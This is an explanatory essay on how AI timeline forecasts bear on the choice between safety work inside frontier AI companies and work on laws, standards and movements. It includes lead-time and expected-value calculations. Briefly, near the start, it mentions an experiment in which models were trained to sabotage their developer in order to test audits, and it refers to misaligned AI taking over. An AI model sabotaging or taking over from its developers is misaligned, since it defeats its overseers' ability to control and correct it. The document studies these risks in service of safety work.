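# How AI timelines affect the choice between safety work inside AI companies and work on laws and norms

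## The two kinds of work and why time divides them

A few companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the world's most capable AI systems, known as frontier AI. Many researchers think these systems could contribute to a catastrophe. Criminals or governments might misuse them, thieves might steal them, and the systems might pursue goals that nobody intended, a failure known as misalignment. Someone who wants to reduce these risks can do lab-based work, which means taking a job at one of these companies, usually called labs, and working on safety, security or company policy. Or they can do institutional work, which means staying outside the companies and working on laws, regulators, treaties, professional norms or public opinion.

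Institutional work usually has a longer lead time (the time from starting work to its first real effect) than safety work inside AI companies. A law does little good if it takes effect after the disaster it was meant to prevent. So the choice between the two kinds of work depends partly on how many years remain before AI transforms the world, and informed people disagree about that by decades.

### Three jobs inside a company

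Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and how to notice when they don't. Much of this work is testing. In one experiment described on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, researchers trained models to openly sabotage the company, then checked whether its pre-release audits would catch them. Within months, an audit can change how a company handles its next model. Research that aims to fully explain what happens inside a model takes far longer. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda (2025) explained why his team at Google DeepMind had moved from that research to methods it could check on today's models.

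A security engineer protects a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief could copy to run the model. Lead times for this work vary widely. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of the company's safety goals, sets a target of July 2027 for most of its many planned security improvements. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) drafts requirements for security that could plausibly stop the most capable states. Its first draft concentrates on measures that companies must plan years ahead to have ready by 2028 or 2029, such as buildings and chips with protective features. Security work at an AI company can therefore have as long a lead time as a law.

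A company's safety policy sets out which safeguards the company must have before it trains or releases a more capable model. For example, stricter protections apply if tests suggest that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic put the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, into effect in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months (Anthropic, 2026), and Anthropic switched on the stricter safeguards for its own models in May 2025. A company can put such a policy into effect quickly and change it just as quickly. Anthropic had issued eight versions by May 2026, one of them a complete rewrite. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI welcomed the new reports that came with the rewrite but worried that rivals would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

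The general case for safety jobs inside AI companies is that insiders may have stronger models, more computing power and closer contact with the people whose decisions they want to improve, according to *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a review by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. The review separates these jobs from most others at the same companies, which mainly speed up AI.

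### Three jobs outside

A legislative adviser briefs lawmakers and helps to write bills. Politicians don't have time to master every subject, so they rely on advisers they trust, and even fairly junior staff can have influence. If a bill passes, it binds companies that would never have followed its rules voluntarily. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* describes the path to influence as long, although opportunities can open and close quickly and US states move much faster than the federal government. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic conceded in February 2026 that federal government action on AI safety was proving to be "a long-term project".

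A standards specialist writes technical requirements that companies can adopt and governments can later enforce. The SL5 draft is one example of how long this takes. Thiergart and colleagues belong to a task force that began work in March 2025 and produced version 0.1 a year later, and adoption comes after that. A treaty specialist works on agreements between governments, such as the shared safety standards that 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* suggests as a way to keep competition over AI from turning into conflict. Rivals must consent to such an agreement, so it is hard to predict how long one will take.

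A movement organiser recruits and coordinates people, which changes what politicians expect voters to reward. A protest can draw attention within weeks, but a movement takes many years to grow. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income. He and Will MacAskill launched it in 2009, and 17 years later more than 10,000 people had joined. Founding a field of expertise can be similarly slow. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to start a field called "AI governance", a phrase Ord did not understand. The field now has hundreds of practitioners.

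The lead time depends on whose agreement the work needs, and the employer is only a rough guide to that. A company's policy team may work on legislation. Anthropic, for example, has promised a proposal in December 2026 on how governments can support independent evaluators and, a month later, either a framework for policymakers who want to influence the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it won't publish one. Governments also employ people to test companies' models, at technical institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* notes that the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead governance work at OpenAI. A tester at the institute may find a flaw that a company repairs before its next release, while a lobbyist at the company waits for the legislature.

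### The terms of the comparison

An AI timeline is a person's estimate of when AI will reach a stated milestone. A spread of probabilities over years is better than a single date, which doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is. The choice of milestone also matters, and two come up very often.

Transformative AI is AI that changes civilisation. Ord offers some rough tests: it could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, or it has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Full automation of AI research means that AI systems can do all the research and development that improves AI. People track it separately because progress might then speed up sharply. Anthropic thinks it plausible that from early 2027 its systems could fully automate, or at least dramatically accelerate, the work of top research teams in some fields, including AI.

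Leverage is how much good a unit of effort does if a given timeline is correct. A year spent improving today's model audits might have high leverage if transformative AI arrives in 2028. If it arrives in 2045, other people will have had time to build better audits, so that year of work will have mattered less.

Career capital is whatever makes a person's later work more effective. 80,000 Hours' *Our new series on building skills* (2024) divides it into skills and knowledge, connections, credentials, character and savings. According to the reference entry *Career capital*, its value is roughly proportional to the length of career that remains, so a short timeline ought to count against long training. But 80,000 Hours said in 2024 that whether to do a doctorate in machine learning does not depend much on one's AI timeline.

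### Ord's essay of 2014

In July 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, Ord published *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. Existential risks are threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects, and Ord wanted to know when, over a span of decades, each type of effort to reduce them is worth most. Much of the later argument about companies and governments uses his considerations, though he was not comparing the two.

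Ord called the reason to wait nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help, so an hour of work is worth more the later it comes, other things being equal. He imagined a woman who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that AI was not the most critical risk, that she picked the wrong part of the problem, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that policy to regulate AI research mattered more. In each case, she would have wasted less of her effort if she had waited until she knew more.

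Other things are not equal, and Ord gave four reasons to start early. One is course setting. If a community is training specialists for one risk when it needs people with more general abilities, it gains more the sooner it changes course. Another is self-improvement, by which he meant lasting gains in capacity that need little upkeep, such as a degree, better habits or political influence. Someone who acquires these early has longer to use them. An organisation can also improve itself, above all by becoming less likely to collapse.

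Growth is work that increases the amount of work available later. Money invested at a few percent a year after inflation buys twice as much labour in two or three decades. A movement can grow faster, perhaps by double-digit percentages a year, until it has reached the people who are easiest to interest, and then levels off. Ord thought one early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred hours of work later. He also warned that rapid growth might dilute a movement, change its core values or make it more likely to fall apart.

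The hundredfold figure depends heavily on how many years the movement has to grow. To turn one hour into a hundred over 25 years, it must grow by about 20 percent a year. At that rate, one hour becomes about two and a half after five years.

The last reason is serial depth. Some work has stages that must be done in order, so adding workers does not remove the wait between them. A builder, for example, must finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. Deep research on a risk might be like this. Ord was least certain of this factor because the examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most.

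Ord took his dates from a recent survey of 174 experts by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. The median estimate for a 50 percent chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among respondents from the "Top 100" researchers in AI. That left 25 to 35 years before most of the risk from AI would arrive. Over that long a period, growth could compound, and a lot of specific research could prove misdirected because it was hard to foresee what would be needed. Ord concluded that the best career advice might change over the decades, from movement building or course setting, to building up flexible resources such as money and influence, and finally to specialist technical work.

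Ord thought it "quite plausible" that specific research done immediately had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, and that early work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. These figures were guesses, and he described the effects only in words and suggested that someone build quantitative models. He made exceptions for early technical research that shows whether a risk is credible, wins academic respect for the subject, or gives donors and recruits something concrete to support. The value of that research still came from its effects on direction and growth.

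Much of Ord's ordering follows from a timeline of 25 to 35 years. With a five-year timeline, the same considerations favor a different order. A movement has little time for its growth to compound, a degree is useful for only a short while, and the danger is close enough to study directly, so the specialist work that Ord left until last should be done now. Serial depth also becomes a tighter constraint, because research with many stages that must be done one after another may no longer fit.

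### The turn of early 2025

By January 2025 many people in AI safety believed they were in roughly that position. Alex Lintz (2025) told them to reconsider their plans in *The Game Board has been Flipped*, a widely read post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where much of this debate takes place. Lintz cited several recent developments. OpenAI had found that its models gave better answers when they computed for longer, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had reproduced the method at far lower cost. OpenAI and its partners planned to invest $500 billion over four years. Donald Trump had returned to the US presidency and looked unlikely to regulate. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both expected human-level AI within three years. Nearly everyone Lintz knew of who had held longer timelines had moved sharply towards timelines of under five years, though Lintz called this evidence anecdotal.

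Lintz concluded that these changes made many existing governance strategies obsolete, and that people should heavily discount any plan that needed several years. Work with the EU and the UK now looked less promising, as did a national version of SB 1047, a California safety bill. Lintz recommended working at a leading lab, arguing that insiders would have the best models and that labs matter more when little time is left. But even on timelines this short, Lintz also recommended work outside the companies, including public communication, mass movement building and contact with the Trump administration.

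Several readers objected in the replies to *The Game Board has been Flipped*. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris wrote that people at labs were mostly in worse positions to do research than people outside, though he agreed that the companies would need safety-minded staff once they built dangerous systems. Holly Elmore, who runs a group campaigning for a pause in AI development, saw no meaningful way for a lab researcher to improve safety. Another reader drew the opposite conclusion about Europe, arguing that if the United States was not going to regulate, EU rules might be the only rules.

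The dispute is partly about how much employees can influence AI companies and partly about how much slow work is worth when nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive. Lintz wanted people to be able to explain how their work would have an impact within a few years, and thought that even a 30 percent chance of a timeline under four years could justify making that scenario the top priority. Ord, who returned to the subject in March 2026, also wants the world to prepare for an early arrival, but suspects that people already working on AI risk undervalue projects that need five years or more. He guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines.

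## Stating a forecast and working out whether the work arrives in time

That guess about slow projects comes from estimating how long the work will take to have an effect and how likely it is that AI will have upset the plan by then. The second estimate means little unless the forecaster says which development in AI would upset the plan.

### Choosing the milestone

Full automation of AI research is usually the earliest candidate for the deadline. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that publishes forecasts and scenarios, calls AI at this level a superhuman AI researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places it roughly where a company would rather have its AIs and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. An alignment researcher at a company could sensibly plan around this point, because afterwards the company has much less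 use for their labour and new models may come faster than people can study them.

A legislative adviser can use a later milestone, because Congress can still pass a bill after a company automates its research. One option is AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, which Lifland and colleagues also describe as AI that can automate all white-collar work. Another is transformative AI, which Ord uses because he thinks it matters most for planning careers and strategies. People mostly want their plans to produce results before that point, and he expects events to disrupt plans that take longer. Transformative AI is probably the better choice for most laws and norms.

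How much the choice matters depends on how quickly one milestone leads to the next. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the claim that AI will soon automate AI research from the claim that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at nearly everything. People often merge the two. If both are true, the adviser may have only months after AI research is automated, but if only the first is true, there may be years left to legislate.

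Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, adds another possible milestone in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. This is in principle the best milestone for institutional work, but nobody would see it pass, so forecasters use milestones they can describe in terms of what AI can do.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

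In March 2026 Ord argued that people should hold broad timelines rather than short or long ones, giving real weight both to the next few years and to dates decades away.

Ord's first reason for holding a broad range is that experts disagree. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in early 2025 that AI comparable to a country of geniuses would possibly arrive by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gave a median date of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. To hold a narrow range, a person has to think it very unlikely that equally well-informed people on the other side see things more clearly, but Ord points out that they do half the time.

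His second reason is that many experts' own forecasts are broad when written out in full. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project and led the writing of the scenario *AI 2027*, is one of the best-known people with short timelines. In March, his median forecast for when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030. He considered 2028 the single most likely year, but gave only a 27 percent chance of such AI arriving by then. His 80 percent interval, which leaves a 10 percent chance on either side, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

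Ord's own forecast for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80 percent interval from 3 to 100 years away. Like Kokotajlo's, it rises to an early peak and then has a long tail. Ord reports that in Epoch AI's 2023 collection of other people's forecasts, every 80 percent interval was at least 50 years wide.

To show what such a spread means for a plan, he divided Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential term:

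| Term | Chance that the milestone falls in it |
|---|---|
| Present term, to January 2029 | 28% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

Ord describes these as chances of transformative AI, but Kokotajlo was forecasting AI that matches top experts. AI could reach that level before it becomes transformative if companies and governments were slow to use it.

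The argument from disagreement assumes that the experts are about equally reliable, so someone with good reason to trust one group's methods can lean towards that group. Some individuals also have narrow forecasts for some milestones. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave separate forecasts in August for AI that could replace a leading company's software engineers. Kokotajlo's 80 percent interval was about three years wide, from January 2027 to April 2030, while Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Their ranges differ this much even though they work together and share a model, so a reader with less information than either has little basis for a range as narrow as Kokotajlo's.

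### The forecasts of November 2026

In November, many forecasters moved their dates earlier, mainly because of a study by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. METR had sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

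Lifland and colleagues all think AI research will probably be fully automated in 2027. Lifland's own median was previously about 2030. On a podcast later that month, Kokotajlo called 2027 slightly more likely than not. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, had just published an essay on the subject, and Buntz quotes it in *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement will set*. Patel thinks AIs as good as the best humans at AI research are a couple of years away, and possibly a couple of months.

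Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety non-profit Redwood Research, gives later dates. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30 percent, up from about 15 percent, and called his guesses unstable. Trevor Levin, writing in the newsletter Multiplier, translates Greenblatt's views into roughly a 25 percent chance by September 2028 and a 50 percent chance by March 2031. Greenblatt updated his forecast in the spring. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, so METR's estimate is a reason to expect him to revise his forecast again.

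Forecasts of when AI will surpass top experts vary more. Lifland and colleagues put the chance that this happens before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent, depending on the author. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* quotes Patel's prediction that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030. In an earlier post that Ord cites, Patel gave 2032 as his median date for AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

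Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo on the podcast. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, they disagree mainly about whether an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at about 20 percent and Kokotajlo at over 50 percent. They differ because Erdil doubts the second of Davidson's two claims, that better AIs could keep improving AI by many orders of magnitude with a fixed stock of chips and data. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040.

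Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on OpenAI's board, has forecast an event similar to Ord's milestone. He gives a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Ord's interval, by contrast, leaves only a 10 percent chance that his milestone arrives in the three years after March 2026. In July, in the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord still thought that transformative AI was likely a decade away.

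There are good reasons not to adopt the earliest dates. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that a few days after METR published its study, OpenAI released richer data about its own research and found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a similar measure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI completes in real work are much shorter than the popular forecasts imply. Mowshowitz, who was not surprised by METR's estimate, puts the chance of full automation of AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. The new evidence justifies moving a forecast earlier but gives much less reason to narrow it, since the two companies' data point to different speeds.

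The earliest forecasts, from Lifland and colleagues and from Christiano, also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Someone deciding whether to work on a law needs a probability of early AI that accounts for the possibility that governments or companies might slow it down. Without that adjustment, these forecasts somewhat overstate the chance that slow work will arrive too late. The adjustment matters most for work on slowing AI development, because its success would delay the milestone itself.

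### The chance of arriving in time

Let L be the lead time of a piece of work, and F(L) the chance that the milestone comes within that time. Then

chance that the work arrives in time = 1 − F(L).

If we assume for now that late work is worth nothing, the expected value of the work is the chance that it arrives in time multiplied by its value if it does.

Ord applied this to writing a book. When he began *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, he wasn't sure he should write it, because he thought powerful AI might be too close. The book came out in time, and he has since met many people who work on the largest risks because they read it. For some years afterwards he believed it was too late to write another, but he now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. A book takes about five years to have a real impact, because the author has to plan it, win a contract and write it, then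 wait for the publisher and for readers. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so F(5) is 0.2 and the book keeps 80 percent of the value he would otherwise have expected.

A discount of that size changes a decision only when the options are close in value. Even if the alternative is certain to do its good immediately, the book is still the better choice if it would do more than 1.25 times as much good when it arrives in time. But the result depends heavily on whose forecast is used. Kokotajlo's March figures put the median less than five years away, so under his forecast the same book keeps less than half its value.

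On the same figures, there is a 28 + 35 = 63 percent chance that AI as good as top experts arrives before a law that takes effect in January 2033, at the end of the next presidential term. That leaves a 37 percent chance that the law is in time. To be worth choosing, the law would have to do about 2.7 times as much good as the immediate alternative if it arrives in time.

Other forecasts give very different answers for the same law:

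| Forecaster | Milestone | Chance that the law is in time |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | AI better than any human expert | about 25% or less |
| Kokotajlo, March 2026 | AI as good as top experts | 37% |
| Greenblatt, as Levin summarises him | Full automation of AI research | under 50% |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | over 50% |
| Ord, March 2026 | Transformative AI | about 70% |

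Two of these entries rest on assumptions. Ord's is a straight-line interpolation between his 20 percent at five years and his median of 2038. Kokotajlo's November entry uses his chance of over 50 percent before 2029, with the remaining probability spread over later years in the same proportions as in his March forecast. The forecasts are also for different milestones, so part of the gap between Greenblatt and Ord doesn't reflect disagreement about how fast AI is improving. Greenblatt's row is relevant only if automated AI research would by itself defeat the purpose of the law.

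Someone who trusts several forecasters can combine their forecasts by averaging the chances in the last column. Weighting Kokotajlo's March forecast and Ord's equally gives the law a little over a 50 percent chance. Averaging their medians, 2030 and 2038, would instead give 2034, which would make a 2033 law look safely early.

### Work that pays off every year

A book may have most of its effect at once, but a law or a degree is useful for as long as it lasts. For these, add up the chances over the years of use:

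expected useful years = (1 − F) for the first year + (1 − F) for the second year + …

On Kokotajlo's March figures, the chance that the milestone has not yet come is 72 percent in January 2029, 37 percent in January 2033 and 24 percent in January 2037. A company safeguard that starts in January 2029 is therefore about twice as likely to arrive in time as the law of January 2033. If that chance falls evenly within each four-year period, the safeguard has about 3.4 expected useful years up to January 2037, nearly three times the law's 1.2. This assumes that the company keeps the safeguard for all eight years.

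Multiplier has a similar calculation for a career decision. Levin imagines someone deciding whether to take a master's degree in public policy during 2027 and 2028. The degree would make their work 40 percent more effective from 2029 through 2036, with no advantage after that. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, the two options tie exactly, because skipping the degree gives seven years of work and taking it gives five years at 1.4 times the effect. When Levin uses a spread of possible dates instead, the degree comes out slightly ahead.

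The degree is worth taking if it adds more useful years than it loses. It loses the useful years of 2027 and 2028, and it adds 0.4 times the expected useful years from 2029 to 2036. On Ord's figures, with straight lines between the points he gives, the loss is about 1.9 years and the gain about 2.3, so the degree is worth taking. On Kokotajlo's March figures, the loss is about 1.6 years and the gain about 1.4, so it isn't. This calculation treats every year before the milestone as equally important, an assumption Levin goes on to reject.

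### Common mistakes with forecasts

The tie in Levin's example came from planning on one number. Kokotajlo thought the milestone was most likely to arrive in the next presidential term, with a probability of 35 percent. On that forecast, a plan that fits only that term has a 65 percent chance of being wrong about when the milestone arrives. Ord adds that such a plan can't hedge against AI arriving early or use the extra time if it arrives late.

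A forecast given as a single date also changes over time. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Kokotajlo's median for that milestone was then late 2029. By April it was mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026), and by August it was November 2027. A three-year project started in January 2026 would have been due to finish most of a year early by the December estimate, but more than a year late by the August one. A project that made sense across the whole range of plausible dates would have needed much less revision.

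Another mistake is to pick the convenient end of the range. Ord expects many government ministers to do this when an expert tells them how uncertain the date is. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because experts consider that credible too. People choosing careers can make the same mistake, citing Kokotajlo if they already want a job at an AI company or Erdil if they would rather work in government. They can guard against this by running the calculation with the forecast that least favours the job they prefer. If that job still comes out ahead, the choice doesn't depend on the forecast.

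Waiting until the date is clear doesn't work either. Ord thinks the uncertainty is very unlikely to go away until the events are upon us, when only hasty and blunt responses will remain. Waiting also delays the result. If the law of January 2033 needs six years of preparation, starting two years later moves it to January 2035, and on Kokotajlo's March figures its chance of being in time falls from 37 percent to about 30 percent. In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz advises people to prepare both for upheaval in 2027 and for a 2029 that looks mostly normal. A plan that works in only one of these cases needs a fallback for the other.

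The last mistake is to treat work as worthless once AI reaches the milestone, as the formula above did to keep the arithmetic simple. Levin argues that people will make many of the most important decisions after such a milestone, including how to use AI's capabilities, if humanity avoids the worst risks. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in a 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that no lab milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

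To allow for this, let r be the share of its value that the work keeps if it comes late. The expected share is then

(1 − F) + F × r.

If the 2033 law would still be a quarter as useful after AI matches top experts, it keeps 37 percent plus a quarter of 63 percent, or about 53 percent of its value. That fraction, r, depends on the work and on what the milestone leads to. A law that makes companies report accidents could remain useful for years after AI research is automated, if governments can still enforce it. If AI has taken over by then, r is zero. So people who agree about when the milestone will come can still disagree about whether slow work is worth doing, because they expect different things to happen next.

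## Weighting the years by how much effort counts in them

A forecast gives the chance that AI will arrive in a particular period. Someone choosing work also needs to know how much good they could do if it arrives then. Suppose a person thinks AI is four times as likely to become transformative in the 2030s as before 2030. They should still prepare for the earlier date if their effort would do more than four times as much good there. In general,

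value of preparing for a scenario = chance of the scenario × leverage in that scenario.

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt compared safety work for AI that arrives early, within 20 years, with safety work for AI that arrives late, in the following 50. The median estimate among his colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute was that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as late AI. But they expected safety to receive ten times as much work in total if AI came late, and they thought present-day work would be 1.5 times as well targeted if AI came early.

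Cotton-Barratt assumed that nobody knows how hard the problem is, so each doubling of the total work adds about the same chance of solving it. An extra year of work then adds a tenth as much to that chance when other people do ten times as much work. By this estimate, work on early AI was roughly three times as valuable (0.22 × 1.5 × 10 ≈ 3.3), even though early AI was much less likely.

These were guesses by a handful of people. The five estimates of how much more work late AI would receive ranged from 1.4 to 30 times, and using those extremes instead of the median gives answers of about 0.5 and 10. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that work attracts more work. If someone adds 1 percent to the total work on a problem, and the total stays 1 percent higher from then on, their contribution isn't diluted if AI arrives later. Counting only this effect, work on late AI came out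 about one and a half times as valuable as work on early AI. He expected the truth to lie between the two calculations. The case for prioritizing short timelines is therefore stronger for work that attacks a problem directly than for work that brings in other people.

### Delaney's arguments for short and long timelines

Oscar Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, lists four reasons to act on short timelines and five to act on long ones:

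| For short timelines | For long timelines |
|---|---|
| Few other people will have had time to work on the problem | People now early in their careers will have more influence |
| The setting is easier to predict | Some work has steps that must follow one another |
| Much of the danger may lie there | Politics may be more favourable |
| Switching to long-timeline work later is easier than the reverse | If disaster is likely by default, the odds of success may be better |
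| | The very best futures may need more time to prepare |

The effect of having few other people working on AI safety is the easiest to estimate. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, estimates that the effective altruism community, which supplies many of the people in AI safety, has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. If work on AI safety grows at that rate, there will be two to six times as much of it by the end of 2035 as by the end of 2027. On Cotton-Barratt's first assumption, an extra year of direct work is two to six times as valuable if AI arrives in 2027 as it is if AI arrives in 2035. Ord thinks this effect is sometimes larger than the discount for the chance that slow work comes too late. The effect is a weaker guide to what a newcomer should do, because specialists may already give the possibility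 of AI arriving early more than its share of attention, even if most governments ignore it.

The same growth weakens the career capital argument. Delaney expects the many young people in AI safety to be more senior if AI comes late, but everyone else will have had time to gain influence too. If someone becomes 40 percent more effective over five years while the total work grows by 60 percent, an hour of their time makes less difference at the end than at the start. The argument is stronger for people whose influence could rise tenfold, such as a junior congressional aide who might later run a committee's staff.

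The near future is easier to predict, which favours planning for short timelines, most clearly in narrow technical work. An auditor preparing for 2028 knows roughly which companies matter and how they train their models, but both may have changed by 2035. People drafting a law that makes AI companies report accidents have much less need to know which company will be leading.

The arguments about danger and about the odds of success point in opposite directions because they apply the same reasoning to different levels of risk. Delaney suggests that someone who thinks disaster unlikely should expect most of the remaining risk to come from unusually early AI, while someone who thinks disaster very likely should look for the scenarios in which humanity has a chance, which may be the later ones. Both can be right if a small effort multiplies the odds of avoiding disaster by the same factor in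 every scenario, because it then changes the probability most when the outcome is close to even. For an optimist who puts the risk at 20 percent with early AI and 2 percent with late AI, the effort removes about eight times as much risk in the early scenario. For a pessimist who puts it at 98 percent early and 80 percent late, it removes about eight times as much in the late one. Whether danger is a reason to give short timelines more weight therefore depends on how likely a person thinks disaster is.

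Delaney argues that the Trump administration may be unusually unlikely to regulate AI, so a plan that assumes a later president may have better prospects. This argument applies much more to federal law than to state law or company policy. Ord adds that by 2035 there may be double-digit unemployment and very strong public feeling about AI. Those conditions could make laws easier to pass, but they would also draw many more people into writing them, so each adviser might matter less.

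### Whether long-timeline work can wait

Delaney also argues that people can move from short-timeline plans to long-timeline ones as evidence comes in, but can't easily move the other way. Taken further, this argument suggests doing only urgent work now and starting the slow work if AI turns out to arrive late. Some urgent work would still be useful in that case. Taylor and MacAskill point out that research for the case where AI arrives early builds a community of researchers who can turn to other problems later.

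The reply is that nobody can build a movement or an institution quickly at the end, and Delaney makes an exception for this kind of work. A movement that grows by 20 percent a year and starts four years late will always be about half the size it would have been. Taylor and MacAskill give the example of candidates for state office, who may need years in that office before they can win more influential positions. They also expect an AI safety field in China to take a long time to build and to matter more if AI comes late. A project can safely wait only if people will get enough warning to finish it, and Ord doubts there will be much warning.

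Acting on short timelines can also close off options. Ord worries that if many years pass without the changes people predicted, the public will treat their ideas about AI risk as discredited. A campaign that predicts disaster by 2028 would lose credibility if none had happened by 2032, while a programme for testing models would not.

Delaney thinks the reasons to focus on short timelines are a bit stronger overall, and suggests aiming at roughly the 30th percentile of one's forecast, the date by which one sees a 30 percent chance of arrival. That date is early 2029 on Kokotajlo's March figures. On Ord's, it is about 2033 if we draw a straight line between the points he gives, which leaves time for a good deal of legislation. Delaney also suggests that people already in AI companies and key government posts aim earlier, and high-school students later, even if they all share the same forecast.

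A reader replied that the list shows what each argument favors but leaves a lot of work to anyone choosing a project. The reader suggested a grid with a rough estimate of the leverage of each action in each period. Levin's proposal assigns numbers to the periods but not to the actions.

### The master's degree, recalculated

In Multiplier's *Timelines to what?*, Levin argues that the key question is when people will make the most important decisions about AI. He expresses this "decision importance" as the share of all consequential choices that falls in each period. Greenblatt endorsed a split of 15 percent before 2029, 25 percent in 2029–2032, 20 percent in 2033–2036 and 40 percent after that. This puts much of the importance after the point when he expects AI research to be automated.

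Levin then applies these shares to the student's choice about a master's in 2027 and 2028, with its 40 percent gain in effect through 2036:

| Way of weighting the years | Without the degree | With the degree |
|---|---|---|
| Useful years, if AI arrives at the end of 2033 | 7 | 1.4 × 5 = 7 |
| Decision importance | 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 | 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63 |
| Decision importance adjusted for leverage | 44 + 24 + 19 = 87 | 1.4 × (24 + 19) = about 60 |

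The degree ties in the first row and comes out slightly ahead in the second, because the eight years after graduation contain three times as much decision importance as the two years of study.

It loses in the third row because Levin gives effort before 2029 three times the leverage of effort in 2029–2036, and effort after 2036 a third as much. Multiplying the four shares by 3, 1, 1 and 1/3 gives 45, 25, 20 and about 13. Dividing each by their total, about 103, gives 44, 24, 19 and 13 percent. Levin takes the reasons for these multipliers from Greenblatt: fewer people will have worked on the problem if AI comes early, and those who do can aim their work better.

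The numbers have a weaker basis. Levin adapted them from the median answers to a slightly different question, in an internal survey that the grantmaker Coefficient Giving ran in 2024, and says they may be totally wrong. The choice is sensitive to the early multiplier. The degree gains 40 percent of 45 points, or 18, and loses 15 points times the early multiplier, so it stops being worthwhile once that multiplier passes 1.2. The multiplier of one third doesn't affect the comparison.

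A rough check suggests that the early multiplier is probably above 1.2. The midpoint of 2029–2036 is five years after the midpoint of 2027–2028. If the total work on AI safety grows by 10 to 25 percent a year, it will be 1.6 to 3 times as large by then, and on Cotton-Barratt's first assumption an hour of direct work will count for correspondingly less. Levin's figure of 3 is at the top of that range, but even 1.6 would make the degree a mistake for this student.

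With the multiplier at 3, the degree would break even if it doubled the student's later impact, or if the student kept up 60 percent of their normal impact while studying, perhaps by working part-time for a legislator. A degree that leads to a job the student couldn't otherwise get might also break even.

The calculation is biased against getting the degree in one way. Levin's reasons for the multiplier of 3 concern scenarios in which AI arrives before 2029, but the calculation applies it to decisions that people make before 2029. If a company automates AI research in late 2028, many urgent decisions will come in 2029 and 2030, after the student has graduated. Applying the multiplier to some of those decisions would narrow the gap.

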